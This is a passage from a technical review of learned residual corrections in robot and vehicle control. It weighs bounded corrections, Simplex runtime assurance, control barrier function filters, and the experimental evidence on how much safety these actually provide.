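This limit was too small to be of much use. With the researchers' constants (*c* = 9.65, *g* = 2.02, *R* = 0.05), it allows a correction of about 0.04 newton-metres at an error of 0.1, while the disturbances the network was supposed to cancel reached about one newton-metre. They therefore multiplied the limit by 3.5 and capped it at 3 newton-metres. They give a formula for how this weakens the guarantee. With their constants, the radius within which the proof confines the error grows about sixteenfold, from 0.05 to about 0.79.

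Even the smaller radius holds only if the natural disturbances that the baseline leaves uncancelled are tiny. The derivation allows only 0.012 newton-metres for them, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that with larger ones the error settles farther from zero. The constants were also estimated in simulation, using the 10th percentile of the baseline's pull and the 90th percentile of the system's sensitivity, so about a tenth of the samples were worse than each value. Kim and colleagues also assumed that a region exists where the proof's conditions hold, because calculating it for six joints is intractable. For these reasons, the word "guarantees" in their abstract is too strong for the deployed system.

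One useful simulation test, which few other studies include, replaced the trained network with one that pushed as hard as it could in the same direction as the disturbance. The error grew far beyond the baseline's without the limit but stayed within the calculated bound with it.

A strict limit can also leave the learned component with little influence. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026) describes earlier work on robot arms in which a stability shield guarded a learned correction to the torque. On arms with many joints, the shield's activation rate reached about 70 percent.

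### Limiting the error of a learned model

A learned component can also predict forces instead of choosing actions. Engineers write down the equations they know, and the network learns the effects those equations leave out, such as wind or an unexpected payload. The controller calculates its action from the combined model. The guarantee needs a bound on the prediction's error, but the prediction can be large.

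Suppose a drone must not pass a wall at *x* = 1, and its position changes by its own command plus an unknown push *d* from the wind. If the engineers know only that *d* is at most 0.5, the drone has to aim at least 0.5 short of the wall. If a network predicts a push of 0.2 away from the wall, with an error of at most 0.1, the drone can aim 0.1 beyond the wall and still not pass it. But if the wind actually pushes the drone 0.3 towards the wall, the same command takes it 0.4 past. Software can enforce a limit on a correction but not on prediction error, because the error depends on the wind.

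*Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine, 2021) treats the learning error as an outside disturbance acting on a contracting system, one in which any two trajectories approach each other exponentially. If such a bound is available, the remaining distance from the intended trajectory is proportional to the learning error. The first example is contracting because the distance between two copies of it with the same inputs shrinks by a fifth at each step, so a model error of 0.1 could displace it by at most 0.5.

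Justifying the bound is harder. *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2025) uses no bound. Its controller changes a command as little as it can while satisfying a safety constraint (a control barrier function) that includes a neural network's prediction of the leftover dynamics. In a test, a 38-gram quadrotor flew past an obstacle in an 18 km/h wind while the network trained on recent flight data. After one encounter with the wind, the quadrotor kept further away from the obstacle. This was an improvement, but the network had to train on data from the wind before it could help.

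*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) added an error bound and had the controller prepare for the worst disturbance within it. Because the older approach of assuming a bound in advance makes the controller too cautious, the paper estimates the bound in flight by conformal prediction. In its basic form, this method holds back some measurements from training, calculates the model's error on each, sorts the errors, and uses a high one as the bound. With 99 held-back errors, the 95th smallest gives a 95 percent bound. The bound is valid if the next error comes from the same conditions as the held-back ones, which is a poor assumption in changing wind.

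The new controller therefore gives recent errors more weight. It also reserves some weight for the possibility that the next error will be larger than any so far, which limits how quickly it can discount old errors. If an error's weight falls by more than 5 percent with each new measurement, no finite 95 percent bound exists. A controller that discounts old errors more slowly keeps using errors from wind that may no longer be blowing. The researchers also cannot measure the true disturbance directly, so they infer the model's error from the drone's observed motion, assuming that the dynamics and the trajectory are smooth enough. A drone that flies out from behind a building into a crosswind may violate that assumption.

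The controller makes 6,000 decisions a minute, so a 95 percent bound that applies to each prediction separately allows 300 misses a minute. Many would be harmless, because a miss matters only if the wind prediction is wrong in the dangerous direction while the drone is close to an obstacle. But misses caused by one gust are likely to happen close together.

### How the guarantees fail

Small departures from the assumptions can use up the whole allowance. The first system is equivalent to *x*<sub>next</sub> = *x* − 0.2*x* + *w* + *r*, where −0.2*x* is the baseline's action. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, for a system that starts at its target.

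| What is true of the system | Worst long-run distance | Largest ε that keeps *x* between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| As designed | 5(0.1 + ε) | 0.1 |
| The baseline removes only a tenth of the distance | 10(0.1 + ε) | 0 |
| The baseline acts on readings three steps old | 7.6(0.1 + ε) | 0.03 |
| The baseline acts on readings four steps old | 11.5(0.1 + ε) | None |
| The baseline does nothing | No bound | None |

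The second row shows the effect of an error in the model. If an engineer wrongly believed that the baseline removed a fifth of the distance, and so allowed a correction of 0.1, the state could reach 2.

A large network takes time to run, so it can easily introduce delay by accident. Gao and colleagues point out that the robot and its surroundings keep moving during sensing and computation, so a command can be out of date before the robot executes it. In *Neural Barriers* the controller receives a new model only twice a second, and in the test wind of 7.6 metres per second the air moves 3.8 metres between updates. Pan and colleagues attribute safety violations in an earlier learning controller to training delays. Delay also makes a forceful baseline riskier. The version that removes half the distance per step and allows a correction of 0.4 becomes unstable when its readings are three steps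 old.

A simple adversarial test would miss much of this. With readings four steps old, a constant push still moves the system to only five times the push in the long run. Reaching the factor of 11.5 requires a push that reverses in time with the system's own oscillation. A test like the one on the robot arm, where the network always pushes in the same direction as the disturbance, finds the worst case only if the disturbance happens to have that timing.

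Actuator saturation removes the guarantee outside a certain range. If the actuator in the first system can push back by no more than 0.2, it reaches its limit at a distance of 1. If a strong gust then throws the state to 1.5, the ordinary disturbance and a correction of 0.1 can cancel the whole push and hold the state at 1.5. The correction is still within its limit, but that limit was calculated for a range the system has left.

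Limiting the correction cannot stabilise a baseline that is not already stable. In the table's last row nothing pulls the state back, so a constant correction of 0.01 moves it by 10 in a thousand steps. *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (2026) adds a limited correction to a frozen reinforcement-learning policy and treats that policy as the stabilising controller, so any guarantee there is only as strong as the evidence that the learned policy is stable.

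## How much do robots gain from a small learned correction?

A factory robot can repeat a programmed motion thousands of times but may fail when a part arrives a few degrees out of line. Roboticists took up learned corrections mainly to fix such failures, so their experiments usually measure how often the robot succeeds and seldom measure how far the worst correction could push it. Two groups independently published the idea of learned corrections in December 2018.

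### The two papers of 2018

Johannink and colleagues, at Siemens and the University of California, Berkeley, had a robot arm lower a block into the gap between two standing blocks without knocking them over. A hand-built controller steered the gripper towards the gap, and a neural network added a correction:

$$u = \pi_H(s_m) + \pi_\theta(s_m, s_o)$$

Here *u* is the command, *s*<sub>m</sub> is the robot's own state, and *s*<sub>o</sub> is the state of the blocks. The hand-built controller π<sub>H</sub> receives no information about the blocks, while the network π<sub>θ</sub> receives both. The reward falls with the gripper's distance from its target and with any tilting or shifting of the standing blocks. Each training step has four parts:

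1. The network computes a correction, and the software adds random noise so that the robot keeps trying variations.
2. The software adds the hand-built controller's command, and the robot carries out the sum.
3. The software stores the state, the correction and the state that followed.
4. It draws a random batch of stored steps and adjusts the network towards corrections that should earn more reward, as estimated by a second network called the critic.

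When the standing blocks were in line, the hand-built controller succeeded in all 20 trials, both alone and combined with the network's learned correction. When the blocks were each left straight or turned 20 degrees either way at random, the controller alone succeeded in 2 of 20 trials and the combination in 15 of 20, a difference far too large to be chance. In about three hours of training on the real robot, the network had learned to nudge the blocks into line, a behavior that is very hard to program by hand.

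The formula does not limit the size of the correction. Johannink and colleagues point out that a well-designed hand-built controller makes the robot's own motion stable, but this holds only when the learned part is left out of the calculation. They argued that their method is safer than learning from scratch, where the robot has to explore a wider range of states, which could be dangerous on real hardware.

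In *Residual Policy Learning*, Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on six simulated tasks, mostly with baselines that had a known flaw. One controller was tuned to push a block with ordinary friction. When the block had less than a fifth of that friction, the controller often pushed it off the table and succeeded only about 45 percent of the time. Adding a learned correction raised success to 100 percent. In another task, the robot had to pick up a hook and drag a block with it, using noisy position readings. The correction raised success from about 15 to about 80 percent, while reinforcement learning from scratch made no progress. Silver and colleagues suggest that the commands of such a poor baseline serve only as hints for the learner. The method therefore did not require a trustworthy baseline, even at the beginning.

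### Why corrections are quicker to learn

To the learner, the baseline is part of the world. If *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′, a learner that outputs a correction *r* faces a world with the probabilities

$$T_{\text{new}}(s, r, s') = T\big(s,\ \pi(s)+r,\ s'\big)$$

where π is the baseline. Any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can work in this altered world, and it does not need to know how the baseline computes its commands.

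Silver and colleagues offer three reasons why learning is faster with a baseline. First, they initially set the network's last layer to zero, so the correction is zero and the robot starts at the baseline's success rate. Second, the baseline solves much of the exploration problem. In most of their tasks the robot is rewarded only for success, and a robot that moves at random may never touch the hook, let alone drag the block to its target. A baseline that succeeds one time in seven provides examples of success almost immediately. Third, the correction may be easier to learn than the whole task.

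To test separately whether better exploration explains the gain, the researchers trained a policy from scratch and let the baseline choose some of its actions during training. Overall, this policy did better than learning from scratch without the baseline and worse than a learned correction. On the noisy hook task, it only began to succeed after five million steps, long after the correction had reached about 80 percent success, so better exploration can't be the whole explanation. The researchers infer, mostly by elimination, that a correction is also easier to learn than a full policy.

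Although the corrections started at zero, success fell below the baseline's level early in training before it recovered, because an untrained critic's estimates of which corrections help are inaccurate. Training the critic alone first reduced the drop. The drop was more extreme in *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues, 2025), where a simulated robot that worked from camera images fell to zero success after the first few learning steps.

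### Correcting robots that learned by imitation

Many recent baselines are neural networks trained to copy human demonstrations. They handle long tasks well but make small errors that add up, and adding more demonstrations helps less and less. In *From Imitation to Refinement*, Ankile, Simeonov and colleagues (2024) found that a simulated robot inserting a table leg levelled off at about 80 percent success, even with 100,000 demonstrations. With 50 demonstrations it succeeded 54 percent of the time, and adding a learned correction raised that to 98 percent. On a peg-in-hole task, a learned correction raised success from 5 to 99 percent. These figures come from the best version saved during training, so they are probably slightly high.

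The gain came partly from reacting sooner. The baseline planned a batch of movements and carried out eight of them, almost a second's worth, before using new observations, while the correction responded ten times a second. When the correction also planned in batches, it reached only 92 percent on the table leg. Most of the baseline's failures also came from small errors, such as pressing the leg down just before it lined up with the hole, which a small sideways movement could prevent.

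*Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (Ankile, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained a correction entirely on a real humanoid robot with two five-fingered hands. The baseline output 870 numbers at a time (30 future positions for each of 29 joints), while the correction output only 29. The only reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure.

| Task | Baseline alone | With correction | Robot data used for the correction |
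|---|---|---|---|
| Put a woolly ball in a box | 14% | 64% | about 15 minutes |
| Pass a package from hand to hand and put it in a box | 23% | 64% | about 76 minutes |

The evaluators compared the two policies from identical starting positions without knowing which was which, so these figures are more believable than most. The improved robot still failed about a third of the time.

### How large should the correction be?

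*Policy Decorator* (Yuan, Mu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the network's output between −1 and 1 and multiplies it by a constant α, so the correction can never be larger than α. The paper tested limits from 0.01 to 1 on a cube-stacking task and from 0.1 to 1 on a task in which a robot pushes a chair. Too small a limit could lower the final success rate, and too large a limit made learning slow. Final results were similar for limits between 0.03 and 0.1 on the cube task and between 0.1 and 0.5 on the chair task. These ranges share only the value 0.1, so a good limit for one task can be a poor one for another.

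A moderate limit on the corrections improved performance. Unlimited corrections improved only three of six tasks with one type of imitation-learned baseline and did badly with another. The tasks needed such precision (one peg had three millimetres of clearance) that random corrections made the robot fail nearly every time, leaving it almost no successes to learn from. Yuan and colleagues also applied the correction on a growing share of steps as training went on. They chose α from the size of the movements in the demonstrations and did not calculate how much correction the robot could safely tolerate.

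A correction of the same size can also have very different effects on different robots. In most of Silver and colleagues' tasks, a command specifies a change in the gripper's position. A correction of one millimetre per step, always in the same direction, could therefore move the gripper five centimetres over a 50-step trial if the baseline did not pull it back. The humanoid's commands are target joint positions, so a constant correction shifts the target by the same amount however long the trial lasts.

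The limit on a correction can be too small for the disturbances the robot meets. *SwingRL* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added a limited correction to a conventional crane controller, which had to lower a swinging block onto four upright pins. In simulated wind of 2 to 5 metres per second, the full system placed the block without touching a pin too early in 89.8 percent of attempts, compared with 53.1 percent for the conventional controller alone. The correction probably accounts for only part of this improvement, because a version with the same kind of correction but without the model that predicts the block's motion reached 57.8 percent.

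In a harder test with delayed and missing camera images, the full system succeeded in 93.8 percent of attempts when the wind was below 4 metres per second and in 50.8 percent when it was between 6 and 8. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to gusts too strong for the correction to counter.

### When the baseline sets the ceiling

Raising the limit does not help when the baseline's whole plan is wrong. Ankile, Simeonov and colleagues found this when they placed parts up to five centimetres from their usual positions instead of 1.5. The correction still helped greatly, raising success at assembling a round table from 4 to 77 percent, for example, but success levelled off between 70 and 77 percent on all three tasks. In the round-table task, the correction eliminated imprecise handling of the leg, which had caused 40 percent of the baseline's failures. A larger share of the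 remaining failures came from parts the baseline could not reach. Even if a correction gets the robot past such a failure, the robot may end up in a position unlike any in the demonstrations, where the baseline's next plan is no better.

Ankile, Jiang and colleagues say their method cannot discover fundamentally different strategies while remaining stable. That may be a little too strong as a general rule. The table-building robot learned to grasp a part from the side when it couldn't reach the centre, although every demonstration showed a grasp from above. But the new grasp was a variation on a plan that was already roughly right.

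Dodeja and colleagues tested a different kind of restriction, in which the robot used the correction only where the baseline was uncertain, to focus learning where it was most needed. They measured uncertainty either by how far the current state was from the training data or by how much several copies of the baseline disagreed. With a fixed restriction, the robot could not outperform the original baseline, so they relaxed the restriction during training until the correction applied everywhere.

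The approach also depends on the baseline being right when it is confident. In two simulated kitchen tasks it wasn't, because it had learned from people moving objects around without a clear goal. Its actions were therefore not reliably good even in familiar states, and the correction failed to improve on the baseline when uncertainty was measured by distance from the training data. Measuring uncertainty by disagreement between copies of the baseline worked better.

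A learner can get around the ceiling by influencing which plan the baseline makes. Some imitation-learned policies turn random numbers into actions, so different random numbers can produce different plans. *RFS* describes a method that learns to choose these numbers as well as a correction to the resulting action. The learner can then use everything the baseline can do, but a limit on the correction no longer limits the learner's influence. Ankile, Jiang and colleagues suggest merging the correction into the baseline, so the next correction can start from a better policy.

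### The Stability Alignment Gate

A correction can also help a robot recover when something changes during operation. In *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts*, Jayasinghe and colleagues froze a walking policy, then suddenly weakened the robot's motors, added mass, or changed the ground's friction. A small network learned a correction as the robot operated, using the leakage that adaptive control uses to limit drift. The Stability Alignment Gate controlled how much of this correction reached the motors.

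The gate adjusts the correction in four ways. It caps the correction, in total and for each joint. If a joint's correction has the opposite sign to the baseline's command, the gate multiplies that correction by a constant below 1. It gives the correction more influence as the robot's reward falls and less as the robot recovers. It also strengthens the correction at joints whose errors persist.

To find out which of these mattered, Jayasinghe and colleagues added them one at a time on a simulated four-legged robot after friction had roughly doubled, and measured how many steps the robot needed to regain half of its lost reward. Neither the frozen policy nor an unrestricted correction reached that point within 4,500 steps. With a size limit, the robot took 3,834 steps. Adding the direction check cut this to 448, the third mechanism to 409, and the fourth to 189. The exact size of the limit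 made little difference as long as there was one, so in this experiment the direction of the correction mattered far more than its size.

The direction check depends on the baseline's commands still being broadly right after the change. If those commands are now too large, the useful correction has the opposite sign and the gate weakens it. The controller that pushed the slippery block off the table in 2018 had this problem.

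The comparison with adaptive control was mixed. The table shows how many steps it took to regain half of the lost reward. Model reference adaptive control is the method described earlier for aircraft, and recursive least squares keeps re-estimating the system's parameters from new measurements.

| Method | Motors at 76% strength | 15% more mass | 2.1 times the friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy alone | Over 4,500 | 1,950 | Over 4,500 |
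| With the gated correction | 3,962 | 168 | 189 |
| With model reference adaptive control | 2,442 | 2,929 | 4,361 |
| With recursive least squares | 2,230 | 2,553 | 4,102 |

When the motors were weak, model reference adaptive control regained half of the lost reward sooner than the gated correction did. This is probably because a weak motor amounts to a lower gain, which an adaptive controller can raise again, while a capped correction may be too small to compensate. But the recovery didn't last. The robot with adaptive control finished at 39 percent of its original reward, below the frozen policy's 43 percent, while the robot with the gated correction finished at 67 percent. PEARL, a policy trained in advance on varied conditions, did better than the gate on both measures, recovering in 3,512 steps and finishing at 91 percent.

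The adaptive controllers also did worse than no adaptation after the change in mass. They assume a known model structure, which a walking robot with a learned policy lacks, so these results are weak evidence against adaptive control in the settings it was designed for.

The evidence from hardware is much weaker. On a real robot arm with weakened actuators, the correction cut the average recovery time from 498 steps to 401, or 19.5 percent. Each average comes from ten trials, with standard deviations of 244 and 186 steps. If the trials were independent, the difference is about as large as its standard error and could easily be due to chance. With a different fault, a dead zone in the actuators, the improvement was only 5 percent. A wheeled robot recovered much faster with the correction, but Jayasinghe and colleagues ran that test once and draw no quantitative conclusion from it.

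### What is verified in these systems?

Robots gain very little provable safety from a small learned correction. Safety depends on a safe baseline, an enforced limit on the correction, and an argument that the two are safe together. The limit is often enforced. In *Policy Decorator*, for example, multiplying by α limits the correction whatever the network computes. The other two are mostly missing. A baseline that fails at its task 86 percent of the time may still be harmless, but nobody has proved that it is.

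Jayasinghe and colleagues assume that the frozen policy is stable, which they describe as an observation about how such policies behave, "rather than a certified property". They prove that the direction check never increases the part of the correction that opposes the baseline, but they say that this is not a stability theorem. When they weakened the simulated robot's motors severely enough, the robot failed both with and without the correction. The correction made recovery faster but did not enlarge the range of faults the robot could survive.

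A conventional baseline does not guarantee safety either. Wang and colleagues limit the correction on their crane and prevent the descent from starting before the block is lined up, yet they state that these measures provide "no formal safety guarantee". The real crane succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 28 percent.

Most of these experiments also measure success but not harm, although a robot can fail harmlessly or succeed after hitting something. The crane study measures the two separately. In the strongest simulated gusts, the block ended up on its pins in 77.3 percent of attempts, but in about a tenth of those it had struck a pin on the way.

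There is some evidence that staying close to a human-like baseline makes a robot gentler. Ankile, Jiang and colleagues found that policies trained without the baseline became faster but too aggressive for a real robot, and they call the baseline an implicit safety constraint. They also used force sensors in the humanoid's wrists to enforce safety limits and separate software to check for collisions between its limbs, and a person supervised the training and reset the scene after every attempt.

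## When is checking each action better than limiting the correction's size?

In the earlier braking example, a car at 20 metres per second had to brake fully, at 5 metres per second squared, to stop for a lorry 40 metres ahead, and a correction of 5 percent caused a crash. On an empty road, the same car could safely accelerate. A fixed limit on the correction applies in both situations, so a limit small enough to prevent the crash would be too small for the learned component to be useful on the empty road.

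A gate replaces the fixed limit with a set of permitted actions that depends on the state. Far from the lorry, the set contains everything the car can do, but at 40 metres it contains only full braking. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) and many other works call such a gate a safety filter.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues originally proposed the Simplex architecture so that engineers could upgrade a control system while it was running. It has three parts: an unverified controller that performs well, a verified fallback, and a small trusted program called the decision module. The design also depends on a set of recoverable states. A state belongs to this set if it is safe and if the fallback's action leads from it to another state in the set. At every decision, the system goes through the same steps:

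1. The unverified controller proposes an action.
2. The decision module predicts where that action would take the system by the next decision, allowing for the worst disturbance.
3. If every possible result is a recoverable state, the system carries out the action.
4. Otherwise, the system carries out the fallback's action.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) gives a short proof of safety by induction for a learned controller. If the system is in a recoverable state and the decision module admits the proposed action, the next state is also recoverable, because the module has just checked it. If the module refuses the action, the fallback takes over, and it always leads from one recoverable state to another. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in recoverable states, all of which are safe.

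As with a limit on the correction, the safety argument holds whatever the unverified controller does, even if someone trained it to cause crashes. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA used a computer proof checker to prove a general version of this argument. To apply it, an engineer has to show that the system starts safely, that the untrusted controller can't do damage between two checks or leave the fallback in a position it can't recover from, and that the fallback stays safe from any position in which it takes over.

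The idea is decades old, but Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, still choose it as the last layer of protection for vehicles and robots that use large pretrained models.

### A worked example

Suppose the car's decisions come every half second, the learned controller may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared, and the fallback brakes fully until the car stops. Before admitting an acceleration *a*, the gate has to add the distance the car covers before the next decision to the distance it would then need to stop:

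$$\text{gap needed} = vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 + \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b}$$

Here *v* is the speed, *T* the time between decisions and *b* the braking deceleration. At 20 metres per second with full acceleration, the car covers 10.25 metres in the half second and reaches 21 metres per second. It then needs 44.1 metres to stop. The gate therefore allows full acceleration only if the gap is at least about 54.4 metres. Holding the speed steady requires only 50 metres.

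The gap required for full acceleration depends heavily on the time between decisions. It falls to 42.8 metres with ten decisions a second and rises to 69.4 metres with one. Slagel and colleagues derive a similar condition for a drone that meets an intruder head-on between buildings and escapes by moving sideways. If the drones must stay 10 metres apart, each flies at up to 15 metres per second and the sideways acceleration is 5 metres per second squared, the manoeuvre must start at a distance of 70 metres, plus 30 metres for every second between checks.

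The guarantee depends on the model and the sensors. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, a gate that allows full acceleration at 54.4 metres lets the car hit the lorry at 9.4 metres per second (34 km/h). If the sensor misses the lorry, the gate allows full acceleration all the way to it. A limit on the correction's size would still hold, but it would help little if the baseline relies on the same sensor. The state must also include everything that matters for safety, which is much easier to arrange for a car than for a software agent.

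### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, the fallback stays in control once it has taken over. That is safe, but a car whose fallback is braking will never reach its destination. Returning control as soon as the gate would admit the controller's action can make the car switch abruptly between full braking and full acceleration. Suppose the car is 54 metres from the lorry and the learned controller always proposes full acceleration. The gate rejects this, and half a second of braking brings the car to 17.5 metres per second with 44.6 metres left. Accelerating at that speed needs only 43.2 metres, so the gate now admits it. Half a second later the gate rejects it again, and the car brakes fully for three and a half seconds. The car never hits the lorry, but passengers would probably find the ride very uncomfortable.

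In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), Phan, Grosu and colleagues return control to the network only when the system is some distance inside the set of recoverable states, and they retrain the network while the fallback is in control. The network keeps proposing actions during this time, but the software only simulates one step of each and gives a large penalty to any that would leave the recoverable states. The network therefore learns from unsafe actions without the real system taking them.

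Phan and colleagues tested this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The rover needs 0.2 metres to stop from its top speed of 0.8 metres per second. With safety margins added, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 metres, and the network gets control back only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which gave the network about 71,000 training updates. They tested the network before and after this retraining from the same 1,000 starting positions, ending a run whenever it proposed an unrecoverable action.

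| Result in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Proposed an unrecoverable action | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than three million further steps of ordinary training, probably because the updates concentrated on situations the rover met. However, the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, and eight failures in 1,000 are still too many to justify removing the gate.

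A second test used a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. No controller can take back insulin it has given, so the fallback can only switch the pump off. The gate therefore has to refuse a dose before blood sugar falls. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network, which proposed an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs. After 61 retraining updates, it did so in none. The gate guards only against low blood sugar. High blood sugar is also dangerous, and switching the pump off does not prevent it.

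### Checking the fallback while the system runs

Simplex requires someone to prove which states are recoverable, and this is often the hardest part. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, in *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties*, point out that many papers assume a verified fallback and a correct switching rule, and so lose the guarantee that Simplex is supposed to provide. Proof tools also tend to find too few recoverable states, because they enclose the possible futures in simple shapes that are slightly too large, and the errors build up over time. The gate then refuses some harmless actions.

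Maderbacher and colleagues start with a small set of states from which the fallback is proven to recover, and they enlarge it on demand. When the unverified controller proposes an action that leads outside the set, the software tries to prove that the fallback could recover from the resulting state. If the proof succeeds, the software adds the state to the set, and the gate will allow the same action next time. Fewer new proofs are needed as the set grows to cover the states the controller usually reaches.

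*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that needs no advance proof about its fallback, which is unverified and may even be wrong. At each decision, the fallback builds a complete plan around the learned controller's proposed command, ending in something the system can safely do forever, such as standing still or flying in separate circles. The decision module simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and the system carries out its first command. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the system continues with the last plan that passed.

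The induction is now on the stored plan. The system starts with a safe plan, and the decision module replaces it only with another safe plan, so a safe plan is always available. Mehmood and colleagues note that safety alone is trivial, since a module that rejects everything is safe. They therefore prove a second theorem, about transparency. The learned controller's commands always go through if it proposes only recoverable commands, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts that plan.

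In simulations of F-16 aircraft that started on a circle and flew towards its centre, Black-Box Simplex was safer than its fallback alone with three aircraft and less intrusive with four. The fallback was a set of neural networks that compress a collision-avoidance system meant for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other, well inside the 500 feet that counts as a near collision. Black-Box Simplex, set to a minimum separation of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone forced the aircraft 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them pass at 1,600 feet and stay much closer to their intended straight routes.

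With 15 aircraft, the closest approach was 1,500.5 feet, half a foot above the minimum. That margin is enough only if the prediction is exact, and these simulations had no wind or sensor error. The check also takes time. The researchers' laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, so checking a one-minute plan for 15 aircraft one at a time would take roughly 16 seconds. The controllers choose a new command every two seconds. For a group of robots with simpler dynamics, the check took about two milliseconds, even when it accounted for uncertainty.

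### Changing the action as little as possible

Simplex replaces a refused action completely, which is often more than safety requires. A control barrier function allows a smaller change. It is a function *h* of the state that is zero or positive when the system is safe, and the gate admits an action only if

$$h(x_{\text{next}}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1$$

The safety margin *h* may shrink by at most a fraction γ per step and never becomes negative. If the proposed action breaks this condition, the filter looks for the closest permitted action, usually measured by squared difference.

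For the car, *h* can be the gap minus the braking distance. The table shows what each kind of gate does at 20 metres per second when the learned controller proposes an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. Negative numbers mean braking.

| Gap to the lorry | Simplex | Smallest change, γ = 1 | Smallest change, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 60 m | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 50 m | −5 | 0 | −2.4 |
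| 45 m | −5 | −2.4 | −3.7 |
| 40 m | −5 | −5 | −5 |

With γ at 1, the filter permits any action from which the car can still recover. A smaller γ makes it intervene earlier and more gently. All three columns show full braking at 40 metres, because nothing else is safe there.

Engineers have to find a suitable *h*, and every state with a positive margin has to offer at least one permitted action. Full braking always qualifies in this example because it leaves the margin unchanged. A machine with several joints is harder. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, filtered a robot arm's torques with a related condition, which requires a learned Lyapunov function to keep falling. If the permitted torques *u* satisfy *b*·*u* ≤ *c*, the smallest change to a proposed torque *u*<sub>p</sub> is

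$$u = u_p - \frac{\max(0,\ b\cdot u_p - c)}{|b|^2}\, b$$

The vector *b* measures how strongly each joint's torque affects the Lyapunov function. Where the torques have almost no effect, *b* is close to zero, and dividing by its square can turn a small violation into a very large torque. On a simulated two-joint arm with no payload, the average tracking error reached 22 radians, or three and a half full turns, compared with 0.5 radians for the baseline. The network's correction was limited to 10 newton-metres, but the formula doesn't limit the filter's own correction. Cirrincione and Fagiolini trace the instability to this division. Switching the filter off near such states reduced the instability but didn't eliminate it, so they think the learned policy also contributed.

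The smallest change at each step can also add up to a large change overall. A drone that flies straight at an obstacle until the filter intervenes needs a harder turn than one that began to turn earlier. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to estimate how much intervention each state will eventually require. The filter uses this estimate to make small early changes, sometimes to actions that are still permitted. In simulated flights past two spherical obstacles from 100 new starting positions, this reduced the total intervention, measured by squared changes, by about half on average. The barrier condition remains a hard constraint, so a bad estimate can waste effort but can't make the drone unsafe as long as the filter's model of the drone is right.

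### The cost of frequent intervention

In theory, a good enough gate doesn't lower long-run reward. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner trained and used behind a perfect filter can reach the same long-run reward as the best policy that never fails. A perfect filter intervenes only when an action would lead to a state from which no policy could guarantee safety. Most real gates are stricter. For example, a car 30 metres from the lorry at 20 metres per second can't stop in time but might be able to change lanes. A Simplex gate whose fallback can only brake would never let the car get that close at that speed. The theorem also doesn't establish how long the learning takes.

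A policy trained behind a gate may depend on it heavily. In another experiment by Phan and colleagues, a learner had to balance a simulated pendulum. The software replaced each unrecoverable action with the fallback's and recorded the fallback's action as if the learner had chosen it, so the learner received no signal about which of its own proposals were bad. In all 1,000 test runs it proposed an unrecoverable action, on average after about 15 of the 500 steps. Learners penalized for such proposals made none. This result is consistent with the theorem by Oh and colleagues, which covers the learner and the filter together, but it means a good safety record behind a gate is weak evidence that the policy itself is safe.

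*Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* reports that Cirrincione and Fagiolini's filter, a shield, intervened about 70 percent of the time on robot arms with many joints. The figure comes from a single simulated arm with seven joints that made a thousand decisions a second, and it applies only to runs that resumed from a partly trained policy and Lyapunov function. In all ten such runs, which had different rewards or conditions, the filter was active at about 70 percent of steps by the end. When training started from scratch, the rate was 36 percent.

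| Seven-joint arm | Steps with intervention | Tracking error (radians) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline alone | None | 0.162 |
| Fresh start | 36% | 0.165 |
| Resumed training | About 70% | 0.178 to 0.186 |

The runs with the most intervention thus tracked 10 to 15 percent worse than the baseline alone. Even the fresh start brought no gain, which Cirrincione and Fagiolini expected because the baseline had an exact model of the arm and left nothing to correct. They attribute the 70 percent to the learned Lyapunov function, which had adapted to the earlier policy, so the filter pushed every new policy back towards the old one. They recommend retraining the function from scratch whenever the task or the reward changes.

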